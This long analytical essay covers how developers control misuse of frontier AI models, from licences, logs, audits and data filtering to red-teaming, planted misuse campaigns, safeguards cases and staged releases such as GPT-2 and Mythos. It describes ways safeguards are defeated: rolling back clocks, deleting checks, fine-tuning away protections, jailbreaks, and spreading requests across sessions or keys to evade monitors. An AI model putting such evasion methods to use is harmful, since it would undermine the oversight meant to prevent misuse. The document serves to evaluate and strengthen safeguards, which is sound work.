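Expiring licences give the developer some control without a network connection. The software checks a signed file that contains an end date, and an engineer brings a new file on a memory stick before the old one expires. If licences last 90 days and the developer learns of misuse on the tenth day, the model can run for another 80. Shorter licences would reduce that time but make the service more fragile, as frequent renewals do in sealed hardware. A dishonest administrator may set the server's clock back to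 keep an old licence valid, and anyone who holds the unencrypted weights can delete the check. Restraining a determined customer therefore also requires sealed hardware that must pass attestation before it receives the key.

The developer can also require the customer to keep logs. To make tampering visible, the software includes in each entry a hash of the previous one, and the customer deposits the latest hash with an outside party every week. If someone later removes an entry, the chain no longer matches the deposited hash. This method detects changes to the log, but not a second copy of the model that someone runs with logging switched off.

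*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to control access to dangerous biological data, two of which would also suit a licensed model. One is to watch for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in activity shortly before an employee leaves, which doesn't require reading any content. The other is to hide a different identifier in each recipient's copy so that investigators can trace a leak. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring lacks good baselines for normal behaviour and that hidden identifiers are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Tracing leaks would discourage careless customers but would not recover a leaked model.

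Audit rights are less useful if the auditor cannot search the logs. Suppose the bank logs 100,000 sessions a month, of which 20 are malicious, and an auditor reads 500 at random. The chance of finding at least one malicious session is 1 − 0.9998^500, or about 10 per cent. For an even chance, the auditor would have to read about 3,500. Now suppose the developer's software ranks the sessions first and places 15 of the 20 among the 1,000 most suspicious. An auditor who reads a random half of those 1,000 is almost certain to find one. The contract should therefore let the auditor run the developer's software on the complete log, on the bank's premises if necessary, and choose which sessions to open. It should also keep the notice period short, because a month's warning gives a dishonest customer time to prepare.

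Like the contracts for vetted access, these terms constrain only customers with something to lose, so they work well for the bank but not for a front company planning a single attack.

### Removing knowledge before release

People can download open weights without signing anything the developer could enforce in practice. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* suggests that developers publish a licence prohibiting harmful uses. It also notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that restrictive terms may drive users to more permissive models. Criminals would ignore the terms, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights after release, so any protection it wants must be built into the model beforehand.

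Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained without information on how to make a pathogen more transmissible has no such knowledge for a jailbreak or further training to uncover. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and only makes the model less likely to use it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. Some models received all the data and others a filtered version. A keyword list first picked out documents that might concern biological threats, and a classifier then judged them more closely. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Because testing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, the team instead used questions about related knowledge.

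The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did no worse on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens of text over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Since 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the original training data, a better-funded attacker could use more, although collecting that much specialised text takes considerable work. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

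The evidence from specialised biology models is more mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. The model did poorly at predicting how changes to a human virus would affect the virus. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Leaving out the data had weakened the model, but anyone with the data could restore at least part of the ability.

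Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control the data as well. Their scheme has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers experiments showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Researchers would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments and could not take away models trained on it. Releasing a model openly is less worrying if attackers can't get the data they need to retrain it. The scheme applies only to new data, not to what scientists have already published. It also assumes that dangerous abilities depend on these particular kinds of data, but the proposal itself cites models that use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive.

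### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it. If a user pastes in a scientific paper, the model can explain the method and help adapt it to the equipment at hand, using skills it learned from harmless texts.

How much protection filtering provides depends on the attacker and on where the model is deployed. Filtering takes real help away from a novice, who may not know which paper to look for, but far less from an expert with a full library. If the model can search the web, it may find the paper for the novice, and a developer that has released the weights cannot stop anyone from connecting a search tool. A filtered model is better suited to an isolated office network with no dangerous documents than to a military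 laboratory that studies pathogens, because the laboratory's files may contain the material the developer removed.

Filtering training data is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is a small part of the data, but finding a flaw in a login page takes the same understanding of code as repairing it. A developer that filtered out everything useful for attacks would probably produce a model that is bad at programming.

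### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers have tried to keep a model's knowledge but make its safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed such a method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the method repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material. It then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy would still perform badly on harmful tasks, while a second objective preserves ordinary abilities. After many rounds, the simulated attacks should make little progress.

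The method prepares the model for the attacks its developers thought to simulate. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, even to its random starting point, could defeat safeguards of this kind that had looked durable in earlier tests. An attacker who has the weights can try as many variations as their resources allow, without anyone monitoring the failed attempts. Filtering holds up better because the attacker has to teach the model something new rather than just undo part of its training.

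Developers should therefore assume that resistance training only delays misuse. It can complement the filtering of training data, since it might make a filtered model less likely to help with dangerous material supplied in the prompt, but it would be unwise to rely on it to make a dangerous model safe to release. Partnership on AI advises developers to fine-tune their own models towards undesirable behaviour before release, and to hold open models to a higher standard than hosted ones because developers can do little about an open model once it is released.

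### Withhold, weaken or accept

The developer should assume that nobody will report misuse and that the recipient will keep the model for good. If severe harm is implausible even then, or if the recipient could do the same harm with an already freely available model, the developer can hand the model over and write down why. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so the second condition will soon cover many models.

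If severe harm is plausible, the developer should provide a weaker model, as long as a capable attacker cannot restore the missing capabilities. The developer should test this with an attacker who has the documents, tools and computing power that the real recipient could get. A filtered model that fails a biology test on its own but passes with three papers in the prompt is not weak enough for a recipient who has those papers. If no version meets this standard, the developer should withhold the model.

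One exception seems justified, for an identified institution with a lawful and important task that no weaker model can perform, such as defending military networks. The developer may accept use it cannot observe if the institution guards the weights, keeps records, and lets someone outside the users' chain of command read them. The written reason should name that person, the harm the developer is accepting, and the date the permission expires. Open release can never qualify, because the developer does not know who the recipients are and the permission would have no end date.

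Under this rule, the bank should get a weaker model for its isolated server, one that can find and repair flaws but is poor at writing exploits. If its engineers occasionally need the stronger model, they can use the hosted version in a workspace that keeps records.

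## Testing the conditions and arguing that they suffice

Suppose the bank has used a hosted model under zero data retention (ZDR) for a year, nobody has found any misuse, and the bank asks the provider to relax its conditions on that basis. The clean record supports the request only if somebody would have noticed misuse had it occurred.

### How much a quiet year is worth

Suppose the provider initially put the chance of serious misuse through the bank's account that year at 20 per cent, and the year passed without any coming to light. If misuse would have been detected nine times in ten, such a quiet year is ten times as likely without misuse as with it, and the probability that misuse took place falls to about 2.4 per cent. If misuse would have been detected only one time in ten, the probability falls to about 18 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a starting probability p becomes p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)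 after a quiet year, where d is the chance that someone would have detected the misuse. When d is zero, the probability stays at p.

Several years without a detected theft are better evidence than one if each year brings a new, independent chance of detection. If that chance is one in ten, a thief who returns every year has a 35 per cent chance of going unnoticed for ten years. But if he goes unnoticed because the provider's software cannot link requests from separate sessions, it will miss him every year, and the later years add no evidence to the first.

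The provider cannot work out d from the quiet record, and victims are little help, because a company that suffers a break-in rarely knows which model, if any, the intruder used. To measure d, the provider needs cases in which it knows misuse happened, and the safest way to get them is to stage them.

### Requirements and a pass mark

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that examines frontier models, sets out a five-step procedure for this kind of testing in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

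The Institute suggests turning a rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The developer also specifies which attackers it means and what it assumes about them. For the bank, a usable requirement might be that the bank or the provider must notice a thief with moderate skills and one stolen key before he has a working exploit. This assumes he has not also taken over the bank's cloud account. If that assumption looks doubtful, the test also needs a second thief who has taken over the account.

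OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a threat model of roughly this type. It covers well-resourced attackers, smaller operations, hijacked trusted accounts, and users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. The bank's thief fits the last two descriptions. Anyone assessing a ZDR deployment could start from such a list and mark the threats that nobody can recognise from a single request, because deletion affects those most.

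The developer should also note what information each safeguard needs. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. ZDR can damage maintenance safeguards without anyone noticing. If the developer improves its classifier by studying successful attacks in its logs, the classifier will work as well as before on the day the developer deletes the logs, but it may fall behind over the following months.

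The developer has to set the pass mark before the test, because a team that wants to launch can usually find reasons to accept whatever result it got. The pass mark should state a minimum detection rate, a maximum delay and a maximum number of false alarms. Without the limit on false alarms, a monitor could pass by flagging everybody.

The result of a safeguard test depends on how the tester measures success. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards for OpenAI and found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. OpenAI also reports that when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the safeguarded model biology requests that it thought the model should refuse, the model refused 82.9 per cent of them. These results are compatible because OpenAI's criteria concerned methods that unlock forbidden help while leaving the model capable, whereas SecureBio counted individual answers,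 some of which may have carried little risk. But a developer that chose between the two measures after seeing the results could describe the same safeguards as unbroken or as failing to refuse about one request in six.

SecureBio's figures also show why the pass mark should protect honest users. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 66.2 per cent of the harmful requests, so Astra was a clear improvement. But the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99 per cent with Sol to 95.3 per cent with Astra.

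### Attacks on the whole system

A red team is a group that tries to defeat safeguards on the developer's behalf. For a deployment decision, it should attack the complete system with every layer switched on and know at least as much as a real attacker could find out. OpenAI let its outside testers see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and its own testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI says it put countermeasures in place.

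Government testers have had more success than the four private organisations. The AI Security Institute reports that its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the Institute's roughly 100 employees had found major gaps in every leading model they had examined.

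The same testers have found some systems harder to break over time. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two systems released six months apart. That is real progress, but it compares only two systems in one field, and a person planning a biological attack could still spend several hours on a jailbreak.

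The cost of jailbreaking a model differs widely between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for much less. A bank could use such a comparison to choose a supplier, but it is less reassuring about a determined criminal, who may consider $14,000 a small expense.

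None of these attacks resembles what the thief did with the bank's key. He never asked for anything forbidden, so he did not need a jailbreak. Safeguards outside the model, such as access controls and monitoring after release, would have to stop him. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report, notes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not address all of the others, including these two.

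### Planting a thief

A provider can test its monitoring with planted campaigns, in which testers simulate misuse through accounts that look ordinary. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by sending staff through security with dummy weapons. The Institute's examples of evidence are red-teaming, tests on fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Planted campaigns would add evidence about behaviour spread over weeks.

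One campaign might copy the thief in the bank illustration. A tester receives a valid key, spreads the thief's three questions over two weeks and hides them among ordinary requests. The target is a network that the testers own, so a successful attack harms nobody. Other campaigns should involve a dishonest employee, a front company with its own account, and an attacker who divides the work between several customers' keys.

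The staff who run the monitor should not know which accounts are false, because they may then look harder than usual. An outside party can hold a sealed list of the planted keys and open it if an investigator is about to call the police or cut off a real hospital.

Testers must use the same privacy settings as the customers whose protection they want to measure. OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring, like ZDR, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs. But under ZDR, two of the main endpoints also ignore any request to store a conversation, so a test under Modified Abuse Monitoring could leave stored conversations that a ZDR customer's account would not contain. A further setting combines ZDR with Private Safety Processing and needs its own test. The GovAI report similarly recommends that developers judge their safeguards for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model.

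The interface can matter too. OpenAI has a separate monitor for AI agents acting outside their instructions, but it does not cover Astra on one of the company's two main text interfaces. On the other, it can check requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier but cannot connect them into a sequence. A misuse monitor with the same limits might catch every campaign on one interface and none on the other. The testers should therefore start with the interface the bank's programs use, then try the one a thief would prefer.

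New accounts are imperfect stand-ins for old ones. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and providers may look more closely at a company they have known for a week than at a bank they have served for two years. Some test campaigns should therefore run inside the accounts of established customers. The bank's head of security would have to agree and would know the dates, but the team that reads the alerts would not know them.

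If the alerts go to the customer, the test has to continue until somebody acts. If the monitor flags a campaign within an hour but the notice sits unread in the bank's queue for nine days, the safeguard has failed even though the software worked. In the front-company version, the testers receive the alert themselves, reply that they were checking their own network, and see whether the provider accepts the excuse.

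Late alerts can greatly change a test's result. Suppose the monitor flags 30 of 40 planted campaigns, but in 12 of those 30 the tester already has a working exploit when the alert comes. The detection rate is 75 per cent, but the provider could have prevented harm in only 18 of the 40 cases, or 45 per cent. The provider should report both figures and how far each tester had got by the time of the alert.

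Anthropic did not give a detection rate when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for monitoring customer-held records. Results from planted campaigns would let customers and regulators compare the system with ordinary 30-day retention. They would also show whether the system can link accounts that belong to different customers.

A test result goes out of date when the system changes. The provider should repeat the campaigns after it introduces a new model, replaces a classifier, shortens the monitoring window or opens another interface. Some campaigns take a month, so a small sample of them may be enough after a minor change. The Institute also recommends reassessment when the provider has changed nothing, because attackers keep developing new methods.

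### What 300 catches prove

If the provider plants 300 campaigns and catches them all, the true miss rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the provider would catch all 300 with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. That is unlikely enough for the provider to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. After a perfect score, dividing three by the number of campaigns gives approximately this limit.

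| Planted campaigns | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limits assume that the campaigns are independent. If the testers write ten scripts and run each one 30 times with different company names, the monitor may catch all 30 copies for the same reason. In the worst case, the provider has learned only as much as it would from ten campaigns, and the limit is about 26 per cent. Writing 300 different campaigns takes much more work than running ten scripts 30 times, so a reviewer should ask how many people wrote the campaigns and how many different methods they used.

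The limit also applies only to campaigns like the planted ones. If none of the testers thought of spreading requests over four customers, a perfect score gives no information about attackers who use that tactic. Testers can bring the planted campaigns closer to real ones by rebuilding known cases, such as the operation in Anthropic's September threat report that reused stolen credentials from one session to the next. They can also tell some campaign authors how the monitor works and let them adapt after each failure. The provider should report the results of those campaigns separately, because an average over easy and hard campaigns hides the score on the hard ones, which matters most.

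### The argument in writing

To show that a deployment is acceptable, someone has to connect test results to an amount of harm. A safeguards case does this in a form that others can check. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptable. The idea comes from industries such as defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, quotes a British defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment matters here because an argument about a logged service gives little support for the safety of the same model under ZDR.

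The paper distinguishes two kinds of argument. If a developer can show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it need not show anything about monitoring. Once the model has the ability, the developer must show that its safeguards control it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. (Its "safety case" is a safeguards case, unrelated to the alert records that Anthropic calls Safety Cases.) The argument concludes that the model does not raise the expected harm in some class of risks above a threshold T. It depends on four main claims.

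| Claim | Proposed support | Weakness when nobody can observe use |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one named route | Experts' judgement of capability tests | Front companies, insiders and well-funded groups fall outside the argument |
| Tests put a cautious upper limit on the risk for the coming month | Red teams, a separate test of account bans, and a model of uplift | Tests on a logged service may not apply under ZDR |
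| The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | Written procedures and continual red-teaming | The developer may hear of an attack late or never |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments; no outsider seems likely to remove them | Customers may control the records, the network or the weights |

The team define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and a budget under $30,000. FAR.AI's $14,000 is within that budget, so even its best results do not rule out a jailbreak that a novice could afford.

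Clymer and colleagues want red teams to have a strong reason to succeed. They would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, drop those who perform much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. The testers choose which harmful requests to try and in what order, which gives them more freedom than a real attacker who needs particular answers. The result is a curve for each tester showing the number of requests answered against time spent.

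Account bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the team measures them separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, but its members receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A different team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

The uplift model turns the testers' time into an estimate of harm. For any situation, expected yearly harm is

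R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t weeks of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all.

Safeguards change p(t). Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could get Q answers a week from an unguarded model, so the questions alone take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes another E(r) weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) weeks. In this analysis, safeguards therefore help by making attackers give up.

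An invented example shows the calculation without the integral. Forty people a year make an attempt. Each needs 100 answers, which takes ten weeks at ten answers a week, and then has a 10 per cent chance of success. Half of them are willing to work for ten weeks, so an unguarded model leads to 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 successes a year. If safeguards add 20 weeks and only 5 per cent of attackers will work for 30 weeks, successes fall to 0.2 a year. If attackers would achieve 0.1 successes a year with no model, the safeguards cut the uplift from 1.9 to 0.1.

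Suppose the developer offers the same model under ZDR. One safeguard in the example case is a daily update that trains the model and its classifiers to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, including those that appear in traffic. If the developer deletes the traffic, it loses that source and has to rely on its red team, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and public reports. If the safeguards then add 5 weeks of work instead of 20, and 35 per cent of attackers are willing to work for 15 weeks, there are 1.4 successes a year and the uplift is 1.3. Most of the protection is lost, even though the model still refuses the same requests on the first day.

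### The weakest premises

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. That works for an uncertain number, such as how many weeks attackers will work, but less well for a mechanism the model leaves out. One assumption, for instance, is that the assistant affects risk only through time. The number of attempts is therefore held fixed, although a helpful assistant might also persuade people to try who would never have started.

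Much of the evidence in the case is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the test requests are representative, estimate how often people try, and assess whether the estimates are cautious enough. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt a biological attack each year, so two careful panels could reach results that differ tenfold. The team call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally more useful than having none. They are right if the developer publishes the range of results, because a single number would look more precise than the inputs allow.

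Whether the one-month rule is fast enough depends on the kind of harm. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is soon enough. The simulated attackers need weeks or months of help, but someone who already has access to a power company's network may need only an afternoon. The team leave such fast attacks as an open problem, so their argument suits slow biological projects much better than the cyberattacks that worry the bank.

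Fable 5 gives some idea of how corrections happen in practice. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, users worldwide regained access to the model on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the US government restricted it. That was well within a month, but outsiders had found the weakness and a government had forced the developer to act quickly. The case is better evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly than that it can detect through its own monitoring when to do so.

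Published arguments are usually less complete than the example. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have outlined their safeguards against biological misuse reasonably well and given decent evidence that they are robust, but it does not consider this a full case. OpenAI calls the safeguards chapter of Astra's system card a public summary of an internal report, and withholds some details because they could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold the full report from the public, but not from a trusted reviewer.

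### One a year or ten

A simpler calculation can help with a decision about a single ZDR programme. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to get access for misuse. Vetting stops 90 per cent of them and lets 20 through. With cross-request monitoring, 5 per cent of those 20 go undetected, so one attacker a year operates unnoticed. If the provider gives up that monitoring and 50 per cent go undetected, the number rises to ten.

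If one in 20 unnoticed attackers causes severe harm, the provider should expect such harm about once in 20 years with monitoring and once in two years without it. A fair comparison would subtract the attacks that the same people would have carried out with an open model. The provider can then check whether stricter vetting, or anything else it offers in place of the lost records, brings the risk back down. To return to one unnoticed attacker a year, vetting would have to let through two attackers instead of 20.

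The multiplication is valid only if the attackers who pass vetting are as easy to detect as the rest, and they probably are not. Suppose 20 of the 200 attackers are professionals and 180 are amateurs. Sixteen professionals and four amateurs pass vetting, which is still 10 per cent of the total. The monitor would miss half of the professionals and none of the amateurs, so its average miss rate over all 200 is still 5 per cent. But eight attackers a year, all professionals, now get through unnoticed, which is eight times the number obtained by multiplying the averages.

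If losing the monitor raises the average miss rate to 50 per cent by hiding all the professionals and 80 of the 180 amateurs, about 18 attackers a year go unnoticed. That is about ten more than with the monitor, much the same increase as in the simple calculation, but the provider was less safe than it believed even before losing the monitor.

A stolen key links the two factors more directly, because a single theft gets past the vetting and weakens the monitoring. Approval can itself reduce detection if vetted customers receive both fewer refusals and ZDR. The number of attempts may also rise, because criminals who learn that a service keeps no records have a reason to prefer it.

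Developers can make some failures less likely to coincide. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. But separate training does not guarantee separate weaknesses, so the provider should test the combination. It can have testers apply for access under false identities, carry out their campaigns if they get in, and count how many campaigns finish undetected. This measures the combined failure rate directly, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

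The individual percentages are also less certain than they look. If the 5 per cent comes from one miss in 20 planted campaigns, the true miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. There could then be more than four unnoticed attackers a year instead of one. A provider that cannot run more campaigns should use the higher figure in its safeguards case.

### Who checks the developer

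The developer knows the most and has the strongest interest in a favourable result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about Astra's safeguards to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Outsiders contributed tests but did not make the decision.

Outside evaluators need access to the system that customers will get. Under the AEF-1 standard, which it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, SecureBio asks for a version as close to deployment as possible, with its tools and safeguards, and another without safety filters, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. For a ZDR deployment, an evaluator should also ask for accounts with ZDR switched on. SecureBio has published some reports independently of the developer. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to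 publish may never be able to disclose a bad result.

Developers can also decline to be tested. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5, which was also available only to selected organisations. Mythos lacks Fable's extra safeguards, so it depends mostly on vetting and monitoring, which outsiders have tested least.

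An evaluator tries to break the safeguards, while an auditor checks that the developer did what it said. An auditor could confirm that the provider deletes ZDR prompts on time, that the planted campaigns used genuine customer settings, and that someone answered the alerts. The auditor is also well placed to hold the sealed list of planted keys. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pressure it, so the contract should prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor mid-audit.

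### What the law requires on paper

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, document adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, offers developers a sample framework whose headings closely follow the code, including model reports, adequacy assessments, document retention, serious incidents and protection for staff who raise concerns. The retention section covers the developer's own paperwork and does not require it to keep customers' prompts.

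Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

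Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or forbids ZDR. Both rely heavily on developers' own promises, which vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, partly because legislators were building such frameworks into reporting requirements. A developer whose framework never mentions planted campaigns can comply with it without running any. Regulators have something definite to enforce if the framework promises these campaigns and names the privacy settings the developer will test.

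Incident reports have the same limitation as the bank's clean record. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so a developer that deletes its records and hears of no misuse may truthfully report no incidents. A regulator who receives such a report should ask what share of planted campaigns the developer caught under the same privacy settings.

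## Releasing in stages, widening and withdrawing access

A developer that cannot yet prove its safeguards work can limit the possible harm by releasing a model in stages. It gives access to a small group of customers first, then to successively larger groups, and decides between stages whether to continue. This lets the developer gather evidence before more people get access. It also gives defenders time to repair weaknesses with the model's help before attackers can use it.

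If the developer cannot see how customers use the model, a stage yields little evidence about misuse. Suppose 50 vetted organisations use a model under zero data retention (ZDR) for three months, a total of 12.5 organisation-years, and nobody reports a stolen key. Even if the developer were certain to hear of every theft, the true rate could still be as high as 24 thefts a year per 100 organisations, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 5,000 organisations would have about 1,200 keys stolen a year. If the true rate were one theft a year per 100 organisations, there would be only a 12 per cent chance of any theft during the stage, so waiting alone does not justify widening access.

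The first 50 organisations are also unlikely to be typical, because a developer usually starts with those that guard their systems well. Many of the next 4,950 will have weaker security.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

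Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model, including the largest version before its release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also monitored public forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out.

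The Cornell result was useful in deciding the next step because it measured how much the larger version would add. The quiet forums were weaker evidence, since capable groups rarely discuss their plans in public. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI had no usage records and could not take back a version it had published. A developer also can't count on a stage lasting as long as planned. Two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI did.

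### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1

In 2026, Anthropic released its strongest models in stages, and because it hosted them, it could also withdraw access. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the first companies to receive Claude Mythos Preview, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Most of the later steps described below come from Anthropic's own announcements, and the figures for 2 June come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

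| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | A small group of companies, about 50 in the first month | Let defenders prepare while Anthropic built safeguards for wider release |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | 150 more organisations in 15 countries, about 200 in total | Protect services and software on which many people depend |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable; existing partners for Mythos | Fable's new safeguards were robust enough |
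| 12 June | Both suspended | Nobody | US export controls |
| 26 June to 1 July | Both restored | Selected US organisations for Mythos, then everyone for Fable | The government approved the first step and then lifted the controls |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning product | Users of that product | Help more teams defend themselves |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone for Fable; vetted US organisations for Mythos | Safeguards that blocked less harmless work |

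The first stage helped defenders considerably. According to R&D World (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the model's help, and partners together found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the second figure overstates the protection gained.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on sufficient safeguards. It declared that condition met 63 days after the first release, citing a bounty programme in which outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. These tests were better grounds for releasing Fable for general use than the partners' good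 conduct, which reveals little about how well a block resists criminals.

The expansion to 200 organisations rested instead on Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to help them, but it doesn't show that they can guard their credentials. Commercial and political pressure may also have contributed to the expansion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

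The government's order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models for such findings would halt almost every new release. This objection is strong against a standard that demands perfect safeguards, but weaker against a short pause, because nobody can tell in the first hours how far a new bypass extends.

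Anthropic later widened access to Mythos while restricting what users could get from it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that Claude Security returns only findings and suggested patches, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. This suits customers whose use the developer cannot observe, because the limit does not depend on anyone reading records. However, someone who has stolen a company's source code could still use the tool to find flaws in it.

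In November, Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2. Claude Enterprise customers can use the new Mythos through Claude Security without joining a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations that want direct access must still apply.

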